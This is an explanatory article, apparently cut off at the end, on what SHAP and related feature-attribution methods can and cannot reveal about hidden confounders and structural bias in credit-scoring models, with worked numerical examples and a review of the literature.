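# What feature attributions can and cannot show about hidden confounders and structural bias in credit models

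## What an attribution is, and what a hidden confounder is

Feature attribution explains a statistical model's output by giving each input a number for how far it moved the prediction from a baseline, such as the average prediction for all applicants. The best-known version is SHAP, a family of methods that compute these numbers with a formula from game theory. Attributions matter to lenders in particular because US law requires them to give rejected applicants reasons. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (Hall, Cox, Dickerson and colleagues, 2021), a review co-written by staff of the lender Discover, also describes how model builders can use attributions against discrimination. They find the features that contribute most to a gap between groups, then search for a model that relies on those features less.

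Suppose a bank refuses a woman a car loan and gives "low savings" as the main reason, which it found by running SHAP on its credit model. She may wonder whether savings really counted for that much in the model. She may also wonder why low savings predict default. Savings may carry a household through a bad month, or people with low savings may tend to come from places where jobs are insecure and family money is scarce, so that low savings and default share a cause. And if the bank turns down Black applicants more often than white ones, largely because of savings, she may want to know whether that difference is justified. SHAP addresses the first question, about what the model used. The answer to the second depends on facts about households, jobs and neighbourhoods, and the answer to the third also depends on law and moral judgement.

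US credit rules already distinguish between whether a lender used a feature and why that feature predicts repayment. A lender that rejects an applicant must explain the decision in a letter called an adverse action notice. *Comment for 1002.9*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, requires the reasons in that notice to be factors the lender actually scored. But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". If the age of the applicant's car was a main reason, the lender must disclose it, even if nobody reading the notice could see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

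### The credit model and the Shapley formula

A credit model is trained on records of past loans. Each record holds what the lender knew at the time of application (income, savings, existing debts, payment history) and a label for whether the borrower later defaulted. A learning algorithm fits a function of the inputs to the labels. For a new applicant, that function gives a predicted probability of default, or a score that rises as that probability falls, and the lender approves applicants whose predicted risk is below a cutoff. The algorithm cannot directly use any variable that is not in the records. Rejected applicants also have no labels, since nobody finds out whether they would have repaid.

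The formula behind SHAP comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in 1953 to share out what a group of cooperating players had won. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave SHAP its name, though a few researchers had already explained predictions this way. The players are now features, and the winnings are the prediction. Write $v(S)$ for the model's expected prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $d$ features in all, which together form the set $N$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

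$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is what feature $i$ adds when it joins the features in $S$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when all the features arrive in random order. So a Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all possible orders.

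Suppose a model has two features, each with two values, and predicts these probabilities of default:

| | Low debt ratio | High debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ample savings | 4% | 8% |
| Low savings | 12% | 32% |

Suppose also that a quarter of all applicants fall in each cell. The rejected applicant has low savings and a high debt ratio, so the model predicts 32% for her. Someone who knew nothing about her would guess 14%, the average of the four cells. They would guess 22%, the average of the bottom row, if they knew only her savings, and 20%, the average of the right-hand column, if they knew only her debt ratio.

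If savings are added first, they contribute 22 − 14 = 8 points, and the debt ratio then contributes 32 − 22 = 10. If the debt ratio is added first, it contributes 20 − 14 = 6 points, and savings then contribute 32 − 20 = 12. Averaging the two orders equally gives savings (8 + 12)/2 = 10 points and the debt ratio (10 + 6)/2 = 8.

The two attributions sum to 18 points, the difference between the 14% baseline and her 32%. Lundberg and Lee call this adding-up property local accuracy, and Sarpong and Commey call it completeness. The order in which features are added matters here because low savings and a high debt ratio are worse together than their separate effects suggest. In a linear model with unrelated features, the order makes no difference, and the attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

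Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive form with three properties. The attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. The proof takes $v$ as given, but defining $v$ involves choices, including how to fill in the features that are not yet known. An interventional attribution fills in the unknown values independently of the known ones, while a conditional attribution fills them in as the data would predict. The two generally differ when features are related, but they agree in the example because savings and debt are unrelated.

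The choice of baseline can also change the reason in the letter. If we compare the same applicant, under the same model, with one particular person who has ample savings, a low debt ratio and a prediction of 4%, savings get 16 points and the debt ratio gets 12. If we instead compare her with a person who, like her, has low savings but who has a low debt ratio and a prediction of 12%, the debt ratio gets all 20 points and savings get zero. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a model that multiplies two inputs, and regard each answer as valid for its own comparison.

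The CFPB's commentary also gives lenders some choice here. They can compare an applicant with the average applicant or with applicants who only just passed, or use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

### Three other kinds of explanation

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), generates artificial inputs around the applicant's, collects the credit model's prediction for each, and gives more weight to the inputs closest to the applicant's. It then fits a simple linear model to these predictions, whose coefficients serve as the explanation.

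Permutation importance shows how much a model relies on a feature across a whole data set. The analyst shuffles the feature's values among the records, which breaks their connection to the outcome, and measures how much the model's error changes. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) expresses this as a ratio, where 1 means the model does not rely on the feature and 2 means shuffling doubles the error.

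A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have been offered it with an income of £45,000.

With a cutoff at 15%, the rejected applicant in the table has two counterfactuals. Ample savings would bring her prediction down to 8%, and a low debt ratio would bring it down to 12%. These are changes to the data, which are not yet actions she can take. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) considers an applicant who needs a higher income. If he changes jobs to get it, his length of employment drops back to zero, which may count against him. If he waits for a raise,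 his length of employment grows and a smaller raise may be enough. Predicting the effect of his action requires some knowledge of cause and effect outside the model.

### A causal graph for credit

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026), a working paper by an AI executive at a New York credit union, gives one for mortgage decisions. In this graph, race affects recorded financial features such as the debt-to-income ratio, and those features affect whether the lender denies the loan. Race may also affect the denial directly, which would be discrimination by the lender. The graph also includes causes that no application form records, such as neighbourhood disinvestment (the withdrawal of money and services from an area), inherited wealth, school quality and wage discrimination by employers.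 These affect both the financial features and the denial.

Most credit models predict default, which is something that happens to a borrower, whereas denial is something a lender does. A graph for default can keep most of the same parts:

- Group membership affects neighbourhood and inherited wealth, through segregated housing and through what earlier generations could or could not pass on. (Rajamanickam's definition does not list this arrow.)
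- Neighbourhood and inherited wealth affect savings and the debt ratio.
- Savings and the debt ratio affect default, because a household with a cushion can survive a lost pay cheque.
- Neighbourhood and inherited wealth also affect default by routes that bypass savings. A large local employer closes, or a parent steps in to cover two missed payments.

The lender records savings, the debt ratio and default, but not inherited wealth or the condition of the neighbourhood. Drawing the graph makes the assumptions visible, but evidence is needed to determine whether each arrow exists and how strong it is.

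A confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them move together whether or not either affects the other. In this graph neighbourhood and inherited wealth confound the relation between savings and default. Since the lender has no record of them, they are hidden confounders. Here is an extreme case, with 2,000 borrowers and invented numbers:

| Neighbourhood | Savings | Borrowers | Defaults |
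|---|---|---|---|
| Well served | Ample | 800 | 40 |
| Well served | Low | 200 | 10 |
| Disinvested | Ample | 200 | 40 |
| Disinvested | Low | 800 | 160 |

In the well-served neighbourhoods 5% of borrowers default, and in the disinvested ones 20% do, whatever their savings. Savings therefore have no effect on default. But the lender cannot see which kind of neighbourhood a borrower lives in. It sees that 170 of 1,000 low savers defaulted (17%), compared with 80 of 1,000 ample savers (8%), and a model trained on these records will correctly predict more defaults among low savers. If a charity topped up every low saver's account, the prediction for each of them would fall to 8%, but the number of defaults would not change. In a real loan book, savings presumably do prevent some defaults, so the difference would be partly effect and partly confounding. The lender could not work out the proportions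 from the recorded columns alone.

A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. Savings are a mediator between group membership and default, because membership affects neighbourhood and wealth, these affect savings, and savings affect default. Whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator depends on which cause and effect are being studied. Neighbourhood, for example, confounds the effect of savings on default but mediates the effect of group membership on savings.

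Structural bias is a group disadvantage that comes from social conditions and is in the data before anyone trains a model. In the graph, it is every effect of group membership that reaches the lender's records through neighbourhood and wealth. Hall and colleagues observe that the discrimination in badly made models is often in the data long before training. Even an accurate record of savings can contain structural bias, because the disadvantaged group really does have lower savings.

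Label bias arises in the outcome column, when unequal treatment helped to produce the recorded defaults. Suppose a man and a woman who are equally reliable each borrow $20,000 over five years, and a dealer charges him 8% interest but charges her 14% because of her race. He pays about $406 a month and she pays about $465. If she defaults and he does not, the record is accurate, but it partly reflects the dealer's conduct. A model that fits such labels well will treat people like her as riskier than they would be at a fair interest rate. The two kinds of bias can overlap, since lenders' past conduct can contribute to a neighbourhood's decline.

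### Group gaps, and why deleting race does not remove it

Suppose the 2,000 people in the table are applying for new loans, and half belong to a protected group and half to a comparison group. In the comparison group, 700 live in well-served neighbourhoods and 300 in disinvested ones; in the protected group, the numbers are reversed. Within each neighbourhood, the two groups save and default at the same rates. The lender uses savings as its only input and approves anyone whose predicted default rate is below 10%, so it approves everyone with ample savings.

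It approves 620 of the comparison group and 380 of the protected group. The adverse impact ratio is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's, which here is 38% over 62%, or 0.61. A ratio of 1 would mean equal approval rates. Hall and colleagues note that the measure has a long history in employment discrimination analysis. The calculation does not include defaults. In this example the protected group defaults more often, at 15.5% against 9.5%, and the difference comes entirely from where people live.

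US law has two main concepts for such gaps. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the main credit discrimination statute does not cover disparate impact. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announces a lawsuit against that change. The savings cutoff is the same for everyone, so on its face the example involves no disparate treatment, and any complaint would be about disparate impact.

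The lender in the example had no data on race. This is usual in the United States, where lenders outside the mortgage business are not allowed to collect it, according to Hall and colleagues. The approval gap appeared anyway because savings are a proxy, meaning a permitted feature that carries information about a protected characteristic. The protected group makes up half of all applicants but 62% of those with low savings.

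Adding features makes it easier to guess whether an applicant belongs to the protected group. Suppose 20% of people in well-served neighbourhoods and 80% in disinvested ones have a high debt ratio, the same rates as for low savings, and that the two are independent within each neighbourhood. Then 68% of applicants with both belong to the protected group. More features of this kind would push the figure towards 70%, the protected group's share of the disinvested neighbourhoods. This limit would be higher in a more segregated city. The algorithm doesn't have to work out anyone's race for this to happen. It is trained to predict defaults, and the same neighbourhoods affect the features that help it do so.

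Rajamanickam's statistical method uses this leakage. In one step, it trains one classifier to predict an applicant's race from financial features and background facts such as census tract and loan type, trains a second on the background facts alone, and compares the odds from the two. If the financial features held no further information about race, the two sets of odds would match for every applicant.

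In the invented example, deleting the proxies as well would leave no features that help predict default. Default there depends only on neighbourhood, so any feature that helps predict it must carry information about neighbourhood, and therefore about group membership. In actual credit files, some features predict default for reasons that have little to do with group. Hall and colleagues searched over the features and settings of an example lending model and found alternatives with smaller group gaps and about the same predictive performance.

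## Why an attribution cannot show causes outside the model

The Shapley formula uses the model, the applicant's data and the distribution of the inputs among other applicants, but no information about why those inputs are related to default. So if two societies produce the same loan records for different reasons, lenders in both will train the same model, and SHAP will give an applicant the same explanation in both.

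### Three worlds with the same model

Let $U$ stand for disinvestment in an applicant's neighbourhood, $X$ for savings, and $Y$ for a default index, which is higher for borrowers who get into worse trouble with their loans. All three have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lender records savings and the default index but not disinvestment. Every noise term is normally distributed and independent of everything else. Disinvestment lowers savings:

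$$X = -0.8\,U + 0.6\,e,$$

where $e$, with variance 1, covers everything else that affects savings. The first two worlds differ in what leads to default:

- In world A, $Y = 0.5U$ plus noise with variance 0.75. Disinvestment leads to default by routes that bypass savings, and savings have no effect.
- In world B, $Y = -0.4X$ plus noise with variance 0.84. Savings prevent default, and disinvestment matters only because it lowers savings.

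The covariance of savings and the default index is −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4 in world A and also −0.4 in world B. Normal variables with the same averages, variances and covariance have the same joint distribution, so the lender could not work out which world it is in from any number of loan records. The best model in either world is $f(x) = -0.4x$. For an applicant whose savings are 1.5 standard deviations below average, it predicts 0.6. The average prediction is 0 and the model has only one feature, so savings get an attribution of +0.6.

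This correctly describes the model in both worlds, and "low savings" would be an accurate reason to put in the applicant's letter. But if a charity raises her savings by 1, her predicted index falls by 0.4 in both worlds. Her actual index falls by 0.4 in world B but does not change in world A.

If the lender could record disinvestment, the two worlds would no longer look alike. The best model in world A would become $0.5u$, with no weight on savings, while in world B it would still be $-0.4x$.

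We can now add a protected group whose neighbourhoods have suffered more, so that $U$ is higher by 1 on average for its members, and keep the model fixed. The group's savings are lower by 0.8 on average, so the model predicts an average default index that is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 higher. This is correct in world B, but the actual gap in world A is 0.50. An auditor with outcomes for each group could therefore find that, in world A, the group's default index is 0.18 higher on average than the model predicts, which the attributions do not show.

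The auditor still could not say where the 0.18 came from. In world A, members of the group have average savings of −0.8 and an average index of 0.5, and within the group the index falls by 0.4 for each additional unit of savings. A member with savings $x$ therefore has an expected index of 0.5 − 0.4(x + 0.8), which is 0.18 − 0.4x. In another world, C, $Y = -0.4X$, plus 0.18 for members of the group, plus noise with variance 0.84. Perhaps dealers there charge the group higher interest, which would be label bias. Worlds A and C have the same joint distribution of group, savings and default.

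| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What affects default | Disinvestment | Savings | Savings and group membership |
| Attribution to savings when $x = -1.5$ | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Change in default index if savings rise by 1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Group gap the model predicts | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Actual group gap | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Residual | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |

The choice of remedy depends on whether the true world is A or C. A programme that raised the group's savings to the average would shrink the default gap from 0.50 to 0.18 in world C but leave it at 0.50 in world A. Ending discriminatory interest rates would help only in world C, because world A has no such rates.

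A residual of zero would not rule out a hidden confounder either. In world A, members of the group might also send money to relatives abroad, which would lower their savings without affecting whether they default. If this lowers $e$ by 0.75 on average, their savings are lower by 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25 in total. The model then predicts the actual gap of 0.50, and its predictions are right for both groups at every level of savings, even though savings still have no effect on default.

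The size of the residual also depends on how the lender trains the model, even if nothing about the borrowers changes. If the lender retrained a linear model in the original world A on equal numbers of borrowers from the two groups, the weight on savings would move from −0.40 to about −0.43, because savings would also serve as a proxy for group. The predicted gap would rise to 0.34 and the residual would shrink to 0.16.

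### When a plot of a model describes the world

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies while the other features keep the values they have in the data. The plot's height at an applicant's value of feature $i$ is $v(\{i\})$, the expected prediction when we know only feature $i$ and fill in the other features independently of it. Interventional SHAP attributions start from this quantity.

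Zhao and Hastie, in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (2021), pointed out that the formula for the plot is the same as one that statisticians use to estimate causal effects from records. Write $X_1$ for the feature of interest, $X_2$ for all the others, and $Y(x_1)$ for the outcome a person would have if something set their $X_1$ to $x_1$. Then

$$E[Y(x_1)] = E\big\{E[Y \mid X_1 = x_1, X_2]\big\}.$$

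If the model is a good estimate of the inner expectation, the right-hand side is the partial dependence plot. But the equation holds only under certain assumptions, the most important being no unmeasured confounding, meaning that the features in $X_2$ account for every common cause of $X_1$ and the outcome. $X_2$ also should not include effects of $X_1$, since holding those fixed would remove part of what $X_1$ does. The data must also include people with the relevant combinations of values.

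So we can interpret a plot of a black-box model causally if someone knows enough about the world to defend these assumptions. In worlds A and B, the plot for savings is the same straight line, with a slope of −0.4. It shows the effect of savings in world B but not in world A, because in world A disinvestment affects both savings and default, and the lender has no record of it.

Later papers sometimes describe this result loosely. Rajamanickam cites Zhao and Hastie as having shown that SHAP cannot separate direct effects from mediated ones. Zhao and Hastie discuss partial dependence plots, and they explain both when such a plot shows an effect and when it does not.

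*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves a result closer to Rajamanickam's claim. It shows that partial dependence plots display "natural direct effects", which are changes in the model's output when one input changes and the others keep their existing values. If group membership lowers savings and the model uses only savings, the partial dependence plot for group membership is flat. The paper also defines a "total dependence plot", in which the other inputs respond to the change as a causal model of the data predicts. That plot would show an effect of group membership. But both plots describe effects on the prediction, which are the same in worlds A, B and C.

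### Interventional and conditional attributions

The choice between interventional and conditional attributions determines whether a feature that the model ignores can get credit. For example, the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ returns the applicant's debt ratio, $x_1$, and ignores $x_2$, the protected group's share of the population in the applicant's census tract, which the lender has deliberately kept out of the model. Both features are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the applicant has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$.

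An interventional attribution fills in an unknown debt ratio $x_1$ from the whole population, regardless of the tract $x_2$, so learning $x_2$ never changes the expected prediction. The debt ratio therefore gets an attribution of 1 and the tract gets 0.

A conditional attribution replaces an unknown debt ratio $x_1$ with its expected value given the known features. If only the tract $x_2$ is known, the expected debt ratio is 0.8, and so is the expected prediction. If the tract is added first, it therefore contributes 0.8 and the debt ratio contributes the remaining 0.2. If the debt ratio is added first, it contributes 1 and the tract contributes 0. Averaged over the two orders, the debt ratio gets 0.6 and the tract gets 0.4.

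The tract therefore gets either nothing or 40% of the attribution, depending on the definition used. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but they approximated these by treating the features as independent to make the computation manageable, which gives interventional attributions. Much of the later dispute began with this difference between the definition and the approximation.

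Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that SHAP's approximation was right and its definition, which uses conditional expectations, was wrong. They considered two binary features that are always equal and a model that returns the first one. When both are 1, the conditional method gives each feature 0.25, even though the second has no effect on the model's output. They found this unacceptable in an explanation of an algorithm, and warned against "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately.

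Janzing and colleagues separate a person's true features from the numbers fed into the program. These inputs cause the output in the ordinary sense that changing an input can change the output. If we set one input by hand, the others stay as they were, so we should fill them in from their usual distribution. This needs no knowledge of how the true features affect one another. Janzing and colleagues state that they are discussing cause and effect within this technical system, and that $Y$ in their diagrams is the program's output, not a property of the external world. The word "interventional" is therefore easy to misread as referring to changes in a person's true features. In world A, the +0.6 for savings is a true causal statement about the program, even though savings have no effect on default.

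Their experiments add less support than their argument does. They used linear models, defined the correct attribution of each feature as its weight times the difference between its value and its average, and measured how far each method's results differed from this. The interventional method came much closer, but for a linear model this "correct" value is the interventional attribution, so the conditional method could not have done better.

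Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on what the user wants to know. They recommended interventional attributions for a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know about the lender's model. To test this, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by each type of attribution, replaced up to ten features with their average values in ranked order, and recorded the model's predicted log odds of default after each replacement. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is good evidence about how to change a prediction, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone became more likely to repay. In world A, the same procedure would lower predicted risk without preventing any defaults.

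Chen and colleagues preferred to spread credit among correlated features when the aim is to learn about the data. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated cluster and drop the others. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones did. Interventional attributions did about as well when the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours. All 40 causes were among the recorded genes, so the experiment had no hidden confounder.

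Chen and colleagues also suggested that auditors could use conditional attributions to look for proxies for a sensitive feature excluded from a model. They trained a model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, but it received conditional credit because it is correlated with features that were. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

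In the three worlds, this approach shows that savings carry information about group membership, but not why savings predict default. Suppose half of the applicants belong to the protected group, and group membership is a second feature that the model ignores. The average prediction is now 0.16 overall and 0.32 for the group. For a group member with savings of −1.5, the prediction is 0.6, and the conditional attributions are 0.36 for savings and 0.08 for group membership. These numbers are the same in worlds A, B and C because they depend only on the model and on how savings and group membership are distributed.

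Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, called the choice a catch-22. Conditional attributions require an estimate of how each of the $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features relates to the other features. They also depend on which features the analyst includes. Suppose we add an exact copy of $x_2$ to the debt-ratio example, perhaps because the same tract data appear under two names. The debt ratio's share falls from 0.6 to 0.47, and the two copies get 0.27 each, or 0.53 together, even though the model has not changed. As Kumar and colleagues note, if one copy were a sensitive feature and the other an innocuous feature that perfectly matched it, two fairness audits of the same function would give different numbers.

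Interventional attributions avoid that problem but require predictions for applicants who could not exist. If a model's inputs include income, monthly debt payments and the ratio between them, filling in the ratio independently produces applicants whose ratio contradicts the other two figures. The training data contains no such applicants, but the model's predictions for them can affect the explanation for a real applicant. A dishonest developer can exploit this by making the model behave well only on the artificial applicants.

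Kumar and colleagues also warn that an attribution may not show whether a person should raise or lower an input to improve their score. Their example is a model with one normally distributed input, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$. A person with $x = 1$ has the highest possible score, 2, and since the average score is 0, the input gets an attribution of +2. Increasing $x$ would lower the person's score, but they might take the positive attribution to mean that it would raise it.

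*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy. It also classifies several papers the opposite way from Chen and colleagues, so anyone reading a SHAP chart should check which formula produced it. Checking the method's name is not always enough. Kumar and colleagues explain that one version of SHAP for decision trees estimates conditional expectations from the training examples in each branch, yet assigns no attribution to a variable that is not in the trees, so an auditor who used it to look for an excluded sensitive feature would find nothing.

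The interventional definition seems to fit adverse action notices in the United States better, because the CFPB's commentary requires reasons to be factors that the lender actually scored, and a conditional attribution could name a factor that the lender never used. For an audit of proxies, the conditional definition at least reflects the relevant correlations. Neither definition uses any information about what causes default.

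### Adding a causal graph

Some researchers have tried to improve Shapley values by building in knowledge of how the features affect one another. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, changed the definition of $v(S)$. It becomes the expected prediction if something in the real world set the features in $S$ to the applicant's values and the other features responded:

$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big].$$

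The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the symbol $do$ to mark an intervention rather than an observation. Janzing and colleagues use the same symbol, but they intervene on the program's inputs, so changing one input does not change the others.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, kept conditional expectations but changed the feature orders they averaged over. An asymmetric Shapley value can average over only the orders in which known causes come before their effects, so a root cause gets credit for its effect through other features. The attributions still sum to the same total, but two features that carry the same information no longer have to get the same credit.

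Heskes and colleagues compared the methods on four causal structures that produce the same distribution of features. The table below applies their comparison to the debt-ratio example, where the model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Each cell gives the credit for $x_1$ and then for $x_2$.

| How the features are related | Interventional | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
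| $x_2$ affects $x_1$ | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| $x_1$ affects $x_2$ | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| A hidden cause affects both | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 |
| Each affects the other | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |

The interventional and conditional columns are constant because those methods use no causal information. The data are the same in all four rows, so the other columns change only because the analyst has specified the row.

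Most analysts do not have a full causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues require less information. The analyst sorts the features into tiers, with causes in earlier tiers than their effects. For each tier with several features, the analyst also states whether the features move together because of a hidden common cause or because they affect each other. Users of *shapr* (2025), an R and Python package that implements both methods, must supply the same information.

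Heskes and colleagues demonstrated their method on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., placing the season before the weather in the causal order. A day in October 2012 and one in that December had almost the same temperature, about 13°C, and similar predicted rentals. Interventional attributions were nearly the same for both days and gave most of the credit to temperature. Causal Shapley values also gave credit to the season, reflecting that 13°C is warm for December and cool for October. This explanation is more natural, and few people would dispute that seasons affect the weather. But the researchers wrote that they had "no clue" how to represent the relations among the weather variables, and treated them as affecting each other.

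Credit features resemble the weather variables more than the seasons. Low savings can lead to debt, debt can reduce savings, and a weak neighbourhood economy can worsen both. Placing features in tiers does not solve this problem, because the method treats any remaining relation between an earlier tier and a later one as an effect. If disinvestment harms both schooling and savings, and the analyst puts schooling first, the method will attribute to schooling some of what disinvestment did to savings. Heskes and colleagues also point out that some effects are not identifiable even with a complete graph and unlimited data.

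Asymmetric values can change abruptly with the assumed graph. Heskes and colleagues give an example with two binary features, where the model predicts 1 if exactly one of them is 1. When the prediction is 1, each feature gets 1/4. If the analyst assumes that the first feature comes before the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, even if the first has no effect on the second. Frye and colleagues advise users to include causal assumptions only after an expert has checked them.

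A correct graph of the features would still leave out the hidden causes in the three worlds. In the third row of the table, the analyst has declared a hidden common cause, and the causal Shapley values attribute everything to $x_1$. The hidden cause gets no attribution because it is not an input, and the inputs' attributions already sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Attributions are even less able to show a common cause of savings and default, because $v(S)$ contains the model's prediction and not the actual outcome. With savings as the only feature, the causal Shapley value is +0.6 in worlds A, B and C.

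*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* describes a related weakness in causal explanation methods. These methods generally assume no unmeasured confounding between the features and the model's predictions, but that assumption fails when the explanation uses broad, understandable concepts instead of the raw inputs. For example, if a model's inputs were individual account transactions and a lender explained its predictions in terms of "financial stability", something missing from the explanation could affect both that concept and the prediction.

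Frye and colleagues come closest to detecting a hidden cause. They simulated two sets of university admissions records, each with gender, test score, department and admission. In the first set, men and women were admitted at different rates only because they applied to different departments. In the second, men also received more informal referrals, which helped them get in but did not appear in the records. Overall admission rates were similar, at 62% for men and 38% for women in the first set and 64% and 36% in the second. Frye and colleagues trained a model on each set and calculated asymmetric values with department always before gender. Gender received almost no credit in the first set but clearly received some in the second.

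This test works like the residual of 0.18. It shows that gender helps predict admission beyond what department explains. It would give the same kind of result if admissions officers marked women down, just as worlds A and C give the same residual. The model in this test had gender as an input. If a lender in world A or C included group membership, it would get the model $-0.4x$ plus 0.18 for the group, and group membership would get some credit even with savings always placed first. But if the lender leaves group membership out, as many must, the test gives group membership a value of zero in every world, including the one with discriminatory interest rates.

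### Features that matter only by correcting others

A feature can receive attribution even if it has no relation to the outcome by itself. A suppressor variable, for example, can improve a prediction by removing noise from another feature.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a blood glucose test for diabetes in patients who ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. In their invented formula, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. What a patient ate that morning has nothing to do with whether they have diabetes, but it affects how to interpret their glucose reading. If the reading is 129 after 20 grams of carbohydrate, diabetes is likely, because we would expect about 93 without diabetes and 133 with it. If the reading is 129 after 100 grams, the breakfast probably explains it, because we would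 expect about 125 without diabetes and 165 with it. A good model therefore lowers its prediction of diabetes as carbohydrates go up, and Shapley values show a large breakfast counting against diabetes. A reader who took those values as medical advice would wrongly conclude that eating a large breakfast helps prevent diabetes.

Suppose a recorded card balance combines long-term debt, which predicts default, with holiday spending, which does not, and the lender also has a record of holiday spending. The best model will subtract the holiday spending from the balance. Spending little over the holidays could then raise an applicant's predicted risk. An attribution showing this would correctly describe how the model used her spending, but a reader could easily take it to mean that frugal people are bad borrowers.

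Statisticians have known about suppressors for decades. According to Martin and Haufe, Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014 that even a linear model's weights can make suppressors look important, and Wilming and colleagues found in 2023 that many popular explanation methods have the same problem. One remedy is to score each feature by its own relationship to the outcome, which would give breakfast a score of zero. But this can miss features that are informative only in combination, as when default depends on whether two features match.

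Martin and Haufe propose a different remedy. When their method measures one feature's importance, it uses a causal graph to treat the other features as if someone had set their values, not just observed them. Setting the glucose level by hand would break its connection with both breakfast and diabetes, so the method gives breakfast no importance. However, the method assumes that there are no hidden confounders outside the graph, and it still treats the feature it is scoring as observed. Savings are the only feature in the three worlds, so the score is the ordinary association between savings and default, and the applicant gets +0.6 in each.

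### Measuring confounding with Shapley values

*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, May 2026) uses Shapley values to measure how much each variable confounds the effect of a treatment, such as a drug, on an outcome. It estimates how much each recorded variable contributes to the bias in the simple difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people, rather than explaining a prediction.

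When an analyst adjusts only for a set $S$ of the recorded variables, the bias that remains is the gap between two quantities. One is the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people who have the same values of the variables in $S$. The other is the average treatment effect for those people after adjustment for all the recorded variables. The Shapley formula divides the total bias, which is the gap when $S$ is empty, among the variables.

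The method assumes that the recorded variables include every confounder, or at least enough of them to remove all the bias. Brockschmidt and colleagues state this assumption, and the calculation also builds it in by defining the bias that remains after adjustment for all recorded variables as zero. The method can therefore rank recorded confounders but cannot detect a hidden one.

The researchers tested the method on simulated data with 17 variables, and it ranked the five true confounders in the top five places in repeated runs. In data from a randomised trial of HIV treatments, the scores were close to zero, as they should be when chance decides who gets which treatment. When the researchers altered the trial data so that some recorded variables affected both treatment and outcome, the method identified those variables.

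In the table of 2,000 borrowers, low savers defaulted 9 percentage points more often than ample savers, entirely because of neighbourhood. A lender could apply ConfoundingSHAP to this difference, with low savings as the treatment. If the lender had recorded neighbourhood, the method would attribute all 9 points to it as confounding. It would show no confounding if the lender had recorded only variables unrelated to neighbourhood, and would attribute the 9 points to the effect of low savings instead.

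## Correlated features: proofs that rankings can fail

In the three worlds, savings got an attribution of +0.6, and anyone who knew the model was a straight line with one input could work out how more savings would change the prediction. Lenders also use models with many inputs and more complicated shapes. For these, as Kumar and colleagues warned, an attribution may not show whether raising an input would raise or lower the prediction. The order of the main reasons may also change if the lender retrains the model on the same records.

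### Guessing how a model responds to a change

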